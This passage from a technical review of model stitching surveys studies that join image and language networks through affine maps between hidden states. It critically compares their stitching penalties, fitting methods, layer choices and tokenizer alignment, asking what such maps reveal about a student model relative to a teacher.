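$T$ is usually an affine map. It acts identically on every token in a transformer and on every image position in a convolutional network. The stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network $F$ minus the error of the intact receiver. If the receiver misclassifies 5% of images and $F$ misclassifies 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

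The stitching layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked for this by using an untrained network as the sender. The stitching penalty was high, especially at late layers, so the stitching layer was not learning the task by itself. When they also retrained the receiver's later layers, they could no longer distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one by the result.

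There are two main ways to train $T$. Task training runs labelled inputs through the whole stitched network and adjusts $T$ to reduce the classification loss. Direct matching ignores the labels and makes the converted hidden states as close as possible to the receiver's own hidden states for the same inputs:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|T(S_{\le i}(x)) - R_{\le j}(x)\big\|^2.$$

For an affine $T$, this is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution.

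Direct matching and task training can give very different maps. For example, a receiver's hidden state might be (1, 1) for every cat and (−1, −1) for every dog, and its next layer might add the two coordinates and answer "cat" if the sum is positive. Direct matching sends the sender's cats to (1, 1), where the sum is 2. Task training might send them to (6, −1), where the sum is 5. The larger sum makes the answer more confident and the loss lower, but no image gives this receiver the hidden state (6, −1).

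### Early results

Stitching goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an error of 43% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They replaced its first layers with those of three similar networks and trained the stitch on the task. The table shows the error of the stitched networks:

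| Stitched at | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on ImageNet and photos of places | Sender trained on photos of places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer to convert the coordinates, the error was above 99%. The first layers were interchangeable even when the network supplying them had been trained on a different task, but the fifth layer was more specialised.

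Bansal and colleagues extended the method to newer networks and found small penalties at every layer. The penalty was at most 3 points between networks that differed only in their random initialization, and at most 5 points between networks trained with and without labels. In one pair of the latter kind, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. This could happen if the networks differ mostly in ways that an affine map can correct or that later layers ignore. Bansal and colleagues also found that a sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000, and concluded that better networks learn better versions of the same hidden states.

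*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared the two training methods on three convolutional networks. Task training kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy in most cases, and at least 80% of it in the worst. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

Csiszárik and colleagues then took the least-squares solution and trained it further on the task. The stitched network's loss fell, but so did the explained variance and the CKA between the converted hidden states and the receiver's real ones. Explained variance had to fall because least squares had already maximised it. But the result shows that the map with the smallest least-squares error is not the one that performs best on the task. When they stitched a network to itself and penalised CKA during training, CKA dropped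 below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy.

### Distant layers that stitch too well

A small penalty does not prove that two layers do similar things, because a layer can also stitch well to one at a very different depth. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) took 16 small image networks with 10 to 18 layers and stitched every block of each network to every block of the others. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at least as deep as the receiver's, as a fraction of each network's length. A layer near the end of one network could therefore stand in for a layer near the start of another.

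Hernandez and colleagues give two possible explanations. A late layer already encodes the class of the image, so the stitch may only need to pass that on. Or the stitch may exploit the receiver by giving it unusual hidden states that happen to produce the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the converted hidden states were from the receiver's real ones. Task-trained stitches typically produced states that were further away than those from directly matched stitches, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

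In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained a detector for each layer of the receiver to distinguish that layer's ordinary hidden states from those produced by unrelated images. In most cases, the detector could completely separate the output of a task-trained stitch from ordinary hidden states, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training started from the identity map. By contrast, stitches fitted by direct matching produced ordinary hidden states when their accuracy was high.

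They also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of how often a layer's best match is its true counterpart in another copy of the network, and added a version within a single network:

| Method | ResNet-18, same network | Vision transformer, same network | ResNet-18, other copy | Vision transformer, other copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitch | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Directly matched stitch | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
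| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Most layers of the vision transformer were more similar to some other layer than to themselves when similarity was measured by task training. The percentages probably overstate the failure, because many stitches were almost equally accurate and small differences decided which one came first. But a measure that gives nearly every pair of layers a high score isn't much use for telling the layers apart.

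### Networks that look at different things

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built pairs of networks that they knew used different information. Their first test used images of handwritten digits on backgrounds whose colour matched the digit. The receiver had learned to classify by shape and the sender by colour. With task training, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver at every layer.

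The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues replaced the digits with plain patches of colour and used a receiver trained only on grey digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits. The stitch also succeeded when they replaced the sender with random noise clustered around ten random vectors.

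Linear algebra explains why this is so easy. Suppose that the sender's hidden states form one tight cluster per class, with centres $c_1, \dots, c_K$. If the centres are linearly independent, then for any targets $t_1, \dots, t_K$ there is a matrix $M$ with

$$c_k M = t_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Ten random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. The stitch can therefore act as a lookup table, mapping "red" to the receiver's representation of "zero" and "green" to its representation of "one". It can also scramble the classes. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label moved up by one, so that the correct answer for a 7 was "8", and the stitch still worked, especially at later layers. Accuracy fell when they spread out the clusters of noise, as this explanation predicts.

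Not every stitch worked, however. An ImageNet classifier stitched into a network that recognises birdsong sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy when only the birdsong network's final classification layer was left, but with only 15% accuracy at the earliest position. Guessing would give 10%. Noise stitched into an ImageNet classifier scored under 5% at the first two positions and 97–100% after that. The receiver's layers limit what a stitch can achieve, but the limits are loose near the end, where the remaining layers do little more than label each cluster.

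The lookup trick should be much harder with language models. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ centres can be linearly independent, so a linear map on a hidden state of width 4,096 can't send each of 50,000 possible next tokens to an arbitrary place. A low penalty on text prediction is therefore better evidence than a low penalty on ten classes of images, although it doesn't rule out unusual hidden states.

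Smith and colleagues also dispute the idea that a sender is better if it improves the receiver. The colour network improved the shape network, but the shape network also improved the colour network at some layers, and they can't each be better than the other. Stitching a network to itself also raised its accuracy, so the stitching layer itself must contribute to the improvement.

### Stricter tests

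Direct matching is stricter because it doesn't use the labels. The stitch must reproduce what the receiver itself computes for a red patch, and a network that has learned only shapes need not distinguish red patches from green ones. Direct matching also takes little computation. Balogh and Jelasity calculated each direct match from 100 images, while task training took 30 passes through the training data.

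But direct matching can be too strict, because it counts errors in directions that don't affect the receiver's later layers. Csiszárik and colleagues' task-trained stitches often worked where direct matching failed, so a failed direct match doesn't show that the hidden states are incompatible.

Direct matching can also be too lenient. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a sender on photographs with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. The receiver had learned from the ordinary photographs. On images with both cues, even direct matching made the two networks look similar at deep layers. A likely reason is that both networks had already sorted the images by class at those layers, so matching the clusters was enough.

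Their own test looks at what the sender ignores:

1. Take a training image and record the sender's hidden state at the chosen layer.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender gives it almost the same hidden state. The sender can now hardly tell the noise from the photograph.
3. Do this for every training image, and train the stitch on the new images. The targets are the receiver's own hidden states or outputs for these images.
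4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the sender relies only on the coloured pixels, the new images must contain those pixels but need not resemble a cat. If they don't, the receiver has no cat features to detect, and its responses give the stitch nothing useful to learn. In this test, agreement between the stitched network and the receiver quickly fell to chance for the sender that relied on pixels. It fell less for a sender trained partly without labels, and least for one that differed only in its random initialisation.

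The extra strictness requires a lot of computation. CIFAR-10, one of the datasets used, has 50,000 training images, and the experimenter must construct a new image for each one, then repeat the process for every sender and layer. Constructing the images also requires gradients through the sender, which would be unavailable for a closed teacher. The method is harder to apply to text because words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels.

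Whether the test measures the right thing is also debatable. Two networks may agree on every real photograph and disagree only on strange images that nobody would show them. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ultimate standard of similarity to check the test against. If the goal is for a student to imitate a teacher on ordinary text, agreement on that text may be enough.

### Vision foundation models

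Most of these experiments used small networks trained on the same few datasets. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large vision models built with different data and training methods. Their main pair was DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images and text. Both have 24 layers, and the main task was to classify satellite images.

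Direct matching worked poorly when the stitch was early in the network. The error at the stitch was tiny, but the difference in the final hidden states was much larger, probably because the receiver's later layers amplified it. Task training alone also worked poorly for early stitches, perhaps because the training signal had to pass back through about 20 frozen layers.

Mai and colleagues got better results by first training the stitch to match the receiver's *final* hidden states, and then training it on the task. The table shows accuracy with DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP2 as the receiver:

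| Stitching layer and training | Layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, task only | 25.1% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| Two-layer network, direct matching then task | 33.1% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Two-layer network, final matching then task | 51.7% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| Linear map, final matching then task | 26.1% | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| Adapted copy of a sender layer, final matching then task | 49.1% | 61.7% | 67.3% |

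At layer 2, the same stitching layer scored 25% or 52% depending on how it was trained. Task training failed here even though a much better stitch existed, which counts against Balogh and Jelasity's suggestion that a failure under task training is still good evidence. The type of stitching layer mattered much less at layers 14 and 22, where a linear map came within about 2 points of the two-layer network. A linear map also scored 50% at layer 2 in the other direction, from SigLIP2 to DINOv2.

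The stitched models easily beat a simple classifier trained on the final hidden states of either intact model, which scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. Most of the gain came from training the stitching layer on satellite images. As a control, Mai and colleagues put the same stitching layer inside a single model. At layer 22, the control scored 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2, compared with 71.8% and 72.2% for the two stitched combinations.

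They attribute the remaining 2 or 3 points to the models' complementary strengths, which seems plausible at layer 22. The much larger gains at early layers are less convincing. At layer 6, the controls scored 41.5% and 50.5%, worse than the simple classifiers on the intact models. A stitching layer that changed nothing should have at least matched those classifiers, so the controls were probably badly trained.

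A stitch doesn't always need to be fitted to each task. When Mai and colleagues matched final hidden states at layer 22 using 1.1 million general images, a simple classifier on the result scored 53.8% on satellite images, compared with 54.7% when they used satellite images for the matching.

The sender's quality mattered more than the receiver's. CLIP, an older and weaker model in these tests, did well when it received a stronger model's hidden states. When CLIP was the sender, the combination performed worse than the stronger model, perhaps because CLIP's early layers had discarded details that the later layers needed.

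### What this means for a student

Suppose a student's first layers, stitched to the last layers of an open teacher, predict text as well as the teacher does. The student's hidden states must then contain the information that the teacher's last layers use, in a form that a simple map can convert. But the student's weights were frozen throughout, so without the teacher's layers it predicts text exactly as well as it did before.

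Lenc and Vedaldi could replace AlexNet's first layer with another network's without losing accuracy, but the rest of AlexNet still did the work of recognising a thousand kinds of object. The result therefore doesn't show that the other network's first layer could do so. The earlier the stitch, the more of the work the receiver does, and the less we learn about the sender from a low penalty.

With a closed teacher, an outsider could use only direct matching. It would show how well the student's hidden states predict the teacher's, but not whether the teacher's later layers would amplify the remaining error.

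The outsider could run the stitch in the other direction, from the teacher's hidden states to the student's last layers. If the teacher is the stronger model, the combination might well beat the student, as strong senders did with CLIP. But the teacher would have to compute a hidden state for every token, and the student's early layers would go unused.

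## Linear maps between transformer language models

Two detailed studies of affine maps between language models seem to disagree about which layers the maps work at. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined models at middle layers with moderate losses, whereas Gorbett and Jana report that maps work only at the last one or two layers. The disagreement matters for a closed teacher because an outsider may not be able to choose which layer's hidden states they see.

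### Fitting a map and testing it

An experimenter can fit the map by direct matching. With the sender's centred hidden states in the rows of a table $H_S$ and the receiver's states for the same tokens in the matching rows of $H_R$, one solves

$$\min_M \|H_S M - H_R\|_F^2 + \lambda\|M\|_F^2, \qquad M = (H_S^\top H_S + \lambda I)^{-1}H_S^\top H_R.$$

The small ridge penalty $\lambda$ stops the weights from growing large where the data hardly constrain them.

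The easiest test of the map is to measure its explained variance on new text. A stricter test is to stitch the two models together and measure the next-token loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the stitched model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 2.36 means the model typically gives that token a probability of $e^{-2.36}$, or about 9%.

One can also test whether the map transfers single concepts. A probe is a list of weights $w$ whose dot product with a hidden state indicates whether a concept, such as positive sentiment, is present. A concept direction $v$ is the average hidden state of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it, and adding it to a model's hidden states steers the model towards the concept. Because a direction is a difference between hidden states, the shift cancels and the receiver's version is $vM$. To use the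 probe on a receiver's hidden state $h$, one first converts $h$ back with a reverse map $N$. Since $(hN)\cdot w = h\cdot(wN^\top)$, the receiver's probe is $wN^\top$.

### Small and large models of one family

Chen and colleagues paired a small model $A$ with a larger model $B$ from the same family, so both had the same tokenizer and training data. They trained a map up, $U$, and a map down, $D$, together on web text. Leaving out the shifts, the loss for one token is

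$$\mathrm{MSE}(h_A U, h_B) + \mathrm{MSE}(h_B D, h_A) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(h_A U D, h_A) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(h_B D U, h_B),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\alpha = 1$. The last two terms penalise a round trip that doesn't return to its starting point. For a chosen layer of the small model, they used whichever layer of the large model had the highest SVCCA with it. The table shows next-token losses when the receiver's remaining layers ran on the converted states:

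| Models (layers joined) | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M (3, 4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium (6, 10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B (20, 33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe performance as close to that of the original models. That seems generous for Google's open Gemma-2 models. Stitching 2B into 9B raises the loss from 2.36 to 3.28, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. Stitching 9B into 2B raises it from 2.52 to 2.73, which increases perplexity by about 23%. None of the six one-way stitches beat the small model alone, although GPT-2 small into medium came within 0.01 of its loss. The maps clearly carry a lot of information, but a large model's later layers did not make better predictions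 from a small model's early layers than the small model's own later layers did.

Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to converted states from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia-160M.

Concept directions gave more uneven results. Chen and colleagues computed the direction from English to each of 20 other European languages in Gemma-2 2B, moved it into the 9B model and counted how often the model answered in that language. The transferred German direction worked 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own. For Swedish, the rate fell from 79% with the model's own direction to 31% with the transferred one, and for Greek it fell from 87% to 4%. Directions transferred better for languages that were more common in web text like that used for fitting. One would expect this from least squares, which estimates the map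 poorly along directions that barely vary in the fitting data. The comparison is noisy, though, since the 9B model's own French direction worked only 9% of the time and the transferred one 69%.

The most practical result is a way to reuse a small model's sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into features, on a large model. One maps the large model's hidden state into the small model's space, applies the autoencoder and maps the result back. The maps are affine, so they merge with the autoencoder's weights into a new autoencoder for the large model. The new autoencoder initially performs poorly, leaving 42% of the variance unexplained for Gemma-2, compared with 21% for the original on the small model. This is partly because the converted features span at most as many dimensions as the small model's hidden state has.

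The converted autoencoder was, however, a useful starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than a random start, even counting the compute for the map, which was about 1% of a full training run. This calculation leaves out the small model's autoencoder, which took about $8.2\times10^{16}$ operations to train, compared with $1.2\times10^{17}$ for a full run on the larger model. Even a 50% saving on the larger run is less than the compute used to train the small autoencoder, so the method saves compute only if someone already has the small autoencoder or wants it anyway. The saving is also on a tool for analysing a finished model, so it is little evidence about the compute needed to train the model itself.

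### Reading one model through another's output head

Gorbett and Jana worked mostly across families. The sender supplied its final hidden state, and the receiver contributed only its output head. Their 34 pairs used models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and they fitted each map on 4,000 examples. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, the percentages of correct answers were:

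| Weaker and stronger model | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Weaker through stronger's head | Stronger through weaker's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M, Llama-3 8B | 22 | 58 | 20 | 49 |
| Gemma-3 270M, Qwen2.5 7B | 22 | 70 | 21 | 68 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3 8B | 42 | 58 | 36 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 70 | 28 | 69 |
| Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 70 | 48 | 68 |

Some asymmetry is inevitable, because the sender does nearly all the computation and the combination can hardly perform better than the sender. When Qwen scores 68% through the head of a tiny Gemma model, the score reflects Qwen's ability rather than any improvement in Gemma. Multiple choice makes it easy to preserve Qwen's answer, since the converted state only has to distinguish four letters. Small gaps in the table also mean little. In another of Gorbett and Jana's experiments, Llama-3 8B scored 58%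 through Qwen's head instead of 48%, matching its score alone.

Generating free text is a much harder test because errors can build up from one token to the next. Two language models graded answers to 100 instructions on a scale from 1 to 10. The better combinations scored 3.9–4.7, while the large models scored 6.5–7.1 on their own. Gorbett and Jana describe this as retaining 60–70% of the quality. But Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 4.0 alone, so combinations built on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters wrote about as well as a model with half a billion. Human graders were somewhat more generous, giving good combinations 3.0 out of 5 and good single models 4.5.

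### Tokenizers

The correlation of 0.898 between text quality and the share of matching tokens covers only the 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters. Matching tokenizers do not guarantee good text, since Llama-3.2 1B scored only 1.8 through the head of Llama-3 8B even though their tokenizers match completely.

The correlation also rests largely on two clusters. Among the pairs of larger models that Gorbett and Jana list individually, all those with a tokenizer match of at most 0.24 scored below 2, and all but one of those with a match of at least 0.64 scored 3.9 or more. In the exception, Qwen2.5 14B scored 1.9 through Mistral-Nemo's head, while Mistral-Nemo scored 4.1 through Qwen's. The tokenizer match is the same in both directions, so it can't explain that difference. The receiver in every listed low-match pair was either a Gemma-3 model or the older Mistral 7B, so the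 low scores might be partly due to those receivers.

Tokenizers probably do matter, however, because the hidden states have to be paired token by token. Gorbett and Jana matched each token of one model with the other model's token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, the next one to end after it. If one model's tokenizer keeps "carburettor" whole and the other's starts with "carb", this pairs a state computed from the whole word with one computed from only its first four letters. The first state is used to predict what follows the word, while the second is used to predict how the word continues. A map fitted to many such pairs learns an imprecise relationship, even if the models represent complete words in much the same way.

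### Maps fitted on unrelated text

An outsider might want to fit a map once, on whatever text is convenient, and use it everywhere. Gorbett and Jana tested this only with embedding models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Cohere. They trained a classifier on one model's embeddings and gave it another's converted embeddings. When they fitted the map on the task's own training text, accuracy fell by less than 3 points in 15 of 16 comparisons across four datasets. They then fitted maps on Wikipedia and film reviews instead:

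| Task | Classifier's own embeddings | Map from unrelated text | Map from unrelated text plus 128 task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 92–93% | 71–86% | 88–89% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 99% | 54–80% | 94–97% |
| Question types | 95–97% | 58–66% | 81–87% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 62–78% | 45–64% | 49–73% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between two models' outputs is largely independent of the task. The maps performed well above chance in most cases, but a drop from 99% to as low as 54% suggests that a general map misses many directions that a particular task needs. Using a few examples from the task recovered much of the loss.

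Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same weakness in maps between language models. Their maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma explained 48–70% of the variance on new text of the kind used for fitting, but only 13–47% on Yelp reviews and question-and-answer texts.

### Why the middle layers seemed to fail

Gorbett and Jana's depth sweep used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. At each depth, they fitted a map between corresponding layers and gave the combination 100 MMLU questions:

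| Layers joined | Qwen into Llama | Llama into Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through | 0% | 0% |
| One block before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last block | 70% | 58% |
| After the final normalisation | 70% | 58% |

They take this as evidence that linear compatibility exists only near the output. But by their description, they passed the converted states straight to the receiver's output head at every depth, so when the map led into layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers, the remaining 16 never ran. The output head is meant to take the last layer's state, as the formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) shows.

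A toy example shows how a perfect map can score 0%. Suppose the receiver's middle hidden state is $(2, 0)$ and its later layers add $(-2, 5)$. The output head takes the first coordinate as the score for "zx" and the second as the score for "mat". The intact receiver ends at $(0, 5)$ and outputs "mat". A perfect map into the middle layer would produce $(2, 0)$, but sending that straight to the head would skip the later layers and output "zx". This fits what Gorbett and Jana observed, since their middle-layer combinations produced fragments of rare tokens.

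The sweep lacks an obvious control, which is to send the receiver's own middle states to its output head. If that also scores 0%, the sweep measures how much the output depends on the remaining layers rather than how well the map fits. The odd result one block before the end has a similar explanation. Qwen's last block may do something essential that Llama's does not, so skipping it would ruin the output only when Qwen is the receiver.

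Gorbett and Jana give another reason for blaming the hidden states, namely that the "ridge residual" reached machine epsilon, about $10^{-12}$, at every depth. They read this as an exact fit to the training pairs. It almost certainly is not one. They had about 1.55 million pairs, while each coordinate of the output has only about 4,000 weights to adjust, so an exact fit would require the two models to be related by a perfect affine map. Their own training curves for another pair of models show errors of about 1.4–1.5. The tiny residual more plausibly describes how precisely the solver satisfied the equation

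$$(H_S^\top H_S + \lambda I)M = H_S^\top H_R.$$

Satisfying this equation means that $M$ is the best linear map available, which may still be a bad one.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, ran the receiver's remaining layers, so their middle-layer results don't contradict the sweep. They stayed within one model family, so their results leave open whether middle layers also match across families. Sadeghi and Becker tested maps across families, between Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, at about 44% of the models' depth. They used only the last token of each text, which largely avoids having to pair tokens. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance in the new model, and concept directions kept 44–93% of their steering effect. The probe figures slightly overstate how well the maps work, because the original probes were close to perfect. On a scale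 that corrects for this, the probes kept 65–79%.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also reports that concept directions transfer between model families. Directions from Gemma, rotated into several layers of Llama, scored within 5.6 points of Llama's own directions on a measure of steering. Plain linear regression did worse than rotation in this test.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to write that word, including the effect of all later layers. They fitted maps between models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others, across 56 cross-family pairs. Steering the receiving model with a converted direction changed the scores of other words much as its own direction did, with a rank correlation at middle depth of 0.85 for the best linear map and 0.78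 for a rotation. At 20–33% of the depth, maps that included the effect of later layers scored 0.85–0.86, while maps based on the output head alone scored 0.44–0.48. Computing these directions requires the model's weights, so an outsider could not do it for a closed teacher.

Middle layers of different model families are therefore partly linearly related, but the converted states are useful only to layers that can process them. None of these studies measured next-token loss after joining transformers of different families at a middle layer. A map that explains half to two-thirds of the variance could still make predictions much worse.

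### A hypothesis about why linear maps exist

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a general rule. If two models share a tokenizer and training data, there should be a layer in each and an affine map $A$ such that $h_R(x) \approx A(h_S(x))$ for any input $x$ of the kind covered by the training data. Their argument, without the constant shifts, is:

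1. The data have a universal set of features, and each input activates some of them. Adding up the active features gives a universal state $u(x)$ with more coordinates than either model has.
2. Each model holds a linear compression of this state: $h_S = uP_S$ and $h_R = uP_R$.
3. To get from the sender to the receiver, undo the sender's compression as well as possible and apply the receiver's, so that $A = P_S^+P_R$, where $P_S^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $P_S$.

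The last step doesn't work in general, because nothing can undo a compression that discarded information. Suppose the universal features are "dog", "French", "legal" and "poetry". A large model keeps the first three and a small one keeps only "dog" and "French". No matrix can recover "legal" from the small model's state. The map is exact only if the source model keeps every feature that the target model keeps, so by this reasoning maps from large models to small ones should work better than the reverse. Chen and colleagues' losses show this pattern.

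Bello and colleagues supported the hypothesis by moving features for capital letters, dogs and French from Gemma-2 2B into the 9B model and using them to steer it. A map from the small model's autoencoder features worked better than one from its hidden states, perhaps because recovering the features from a hidden state loses information.

Their other evidence looks much weaker. They took the 16,384 feature vectors of an autoencoder for each model and fitted a linear map from the 9B model's vectors, which have 3,584 coordinates, to the 2B model's. The total error was about 114, which they consider small. If every vector has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the total size of the target is $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, and a fit to unrelated vectors would leave an error of about $\sqrt{16{,}384 - 3{,}584} \approx 113$. The fit would then be no better than chance. This wouldn't refute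 the hypothesis, because there is no reason to expect feature 500 in one autoencoder to correspond to feature 500 in the other.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* offers better evidence that models of one family share a structure, at least in their token tables. It compares the cosines between 20,000 tokens' vectors across models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama-3 families but low within Gemma-2. In the larger Llama-3 models, which have separate input and output tables, they were high only for the output vectors. A least-squares map fitted on 100,000 output vectors, without running any text, was enough to transfer a direction for preferring immediate rewards between Llama models. Fitting this map requires the output vectors, which outsiders can't see in a closed teacher.

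### What a narrower student can express

When a student of width 1,024 sends its states to a teacher of width 4,096, an affine map can only place them in a flat subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the teacher's principal components, from largest to smallest, the map's explained variance is at most

$$R^2 \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{1024}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{4096}\lambda_i}.$$

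This limit can be close to 1 because a few directions often account for most of the variance. However, the directions left out may still affect which word the model predicts next.

Chen and colleagues' round trips put an upper bound on how much the rank limit increases the loss. When they converted Gemma-2 9B's states down to the 2B model's 2,304 coordinates and back up to 3,584, the loss rose from 2.36 to 2.66. The rank limit therefore accounts for at most 0.30 of the 0.92 increase in loss from stitching 2B into 9B. The same calculation gives at most 0.04 of 0.31 for GPT-2 and 0.15 of 0.85 for Pythia. The narrower state has room for most of what the large model's later layers use, and most of the increase arises because the small model's state doesn't contain that information in a form that a linear map can extract.

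Chen and colleagues split GPT-2 small's features into structural ones, such as the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as food or animals. Structural features transferred fairly consistently to GPT-2 medium, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a small student could express a teacher's grammar and common concepts through a linear map, but not the finer distinctions it never learned.

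A nonlinear map might extract slightly more than a linear one. *BridgeKV* (2026) describes a system in which Llama-3.1 8B reads a document and Llama-3.2 1B writes the answer, using converted copies of the attention data that the larger model stored for each token. On questions about stories, a linear conversion scored 64.4 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, and adding a nonlinear correction raised the score to 67.0. But even a perfect converter can only use what the sending model has computed. If a student has not learned to tell two legal terms apart, it gives both the same hidden state, and any map, linear or not, sends them to the same point in the teacher's space.

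## Maps between different architectures

Most of the language models in the previous sections were transformers, but an outsider may not know whether a closed teacher is one. Fitting a map doesn't require this knowledge. The least-squares formula takes two tables of hidden states with matching rows, and nothing in it depends on how either network computed them. Some other facts about the teacher do matter:

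| Fact about the teacher | Does fitting a map require it? | Where an outsider could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Yes | The number of coordinates in a vector |
| Average and scale of each coordinate | Yes, for most methods | The vectors themselves |
| Where each token ends in the text | Yes, to pair vectors token by token | The tokenizer, or positions supplied with the vectors |
| Which layer the vectors come from | No, but it affects which student layers fit best | Comparing the fit across student layers |
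| Total depth | No | – |
| Attention, recurrence or expert routing | No, but it may affect the fit | – |

Maps between models need to account for the scale of hidden states. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical length of a hidden state differed by three orders of magnitude across four models of similar size. A text's first token can also distort the data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found that the first token's hidden state was so large in some transformers that, when hidden states were averaged over all tokens, the averages for almost any two words had a cosine of about 1. Leaving out the first token fixed this. An outsider could spot such a vector by its length, without knowing what produced it.

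### Pairing tokens by character position

One tokenizer may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". To align such sequences, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, step through both at once. If the next token in each sequence has the same text, they pair the two tokens. Otherwise, they extend the shorter piece until both pieces cover the same text, then pair the hidden states of the last token in each. They would pair "1989" with "9" and drop "198". Gorbett and Jana's rule would also pair "198" with "1989", which makes the map less precise.

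*CSD* (2026) describes a similar method that uses character positions in the original text. A piece starts at a character where a token starts in each model, and ends at a character where a token ends in each model.

Mismatched tokenizers cause surprisingly few alignment problems on English web text. Ognev and colleagues aligned four tokenizers at once, and 93% of the matched pieces were a single token in every model. The matched positions made up 91–93% of each model's tokens. Only nine of about 11,500 passages failed to align fully. Seven contained scripts such as Khmer, in which some tokenizers split individual characters, and the other two contained 17-digit identifiers.

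Ognev and colleagues had all four tokenizers. Without a closed teacher's tokenizer, the number of vectors it returns gives the number of tokens in a text, but not where each token ends, except for the last, which ends where the text does. Experiments that use only last tokens avoid this problem, but they get one pair per text instead of hundreds.

### Searching for the layer

Researchers often pair layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through both models. In an example from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), this works only roughly. A text had similar nearest neighbours at layer 30 of Llama-3.1 8B and layer 40 of Gemma-2 9B, and also at layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the first pair is at nearly the same relative depth (94% and 95%), but the second pair is at 31% and 48%.

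Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned the correspondence between layers instead. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, giving 42 ordered pairs. Their map predicts each layer of the target model from a weighted mixture of all the source model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. They trained it on last-token states from about 1,000 conversations.

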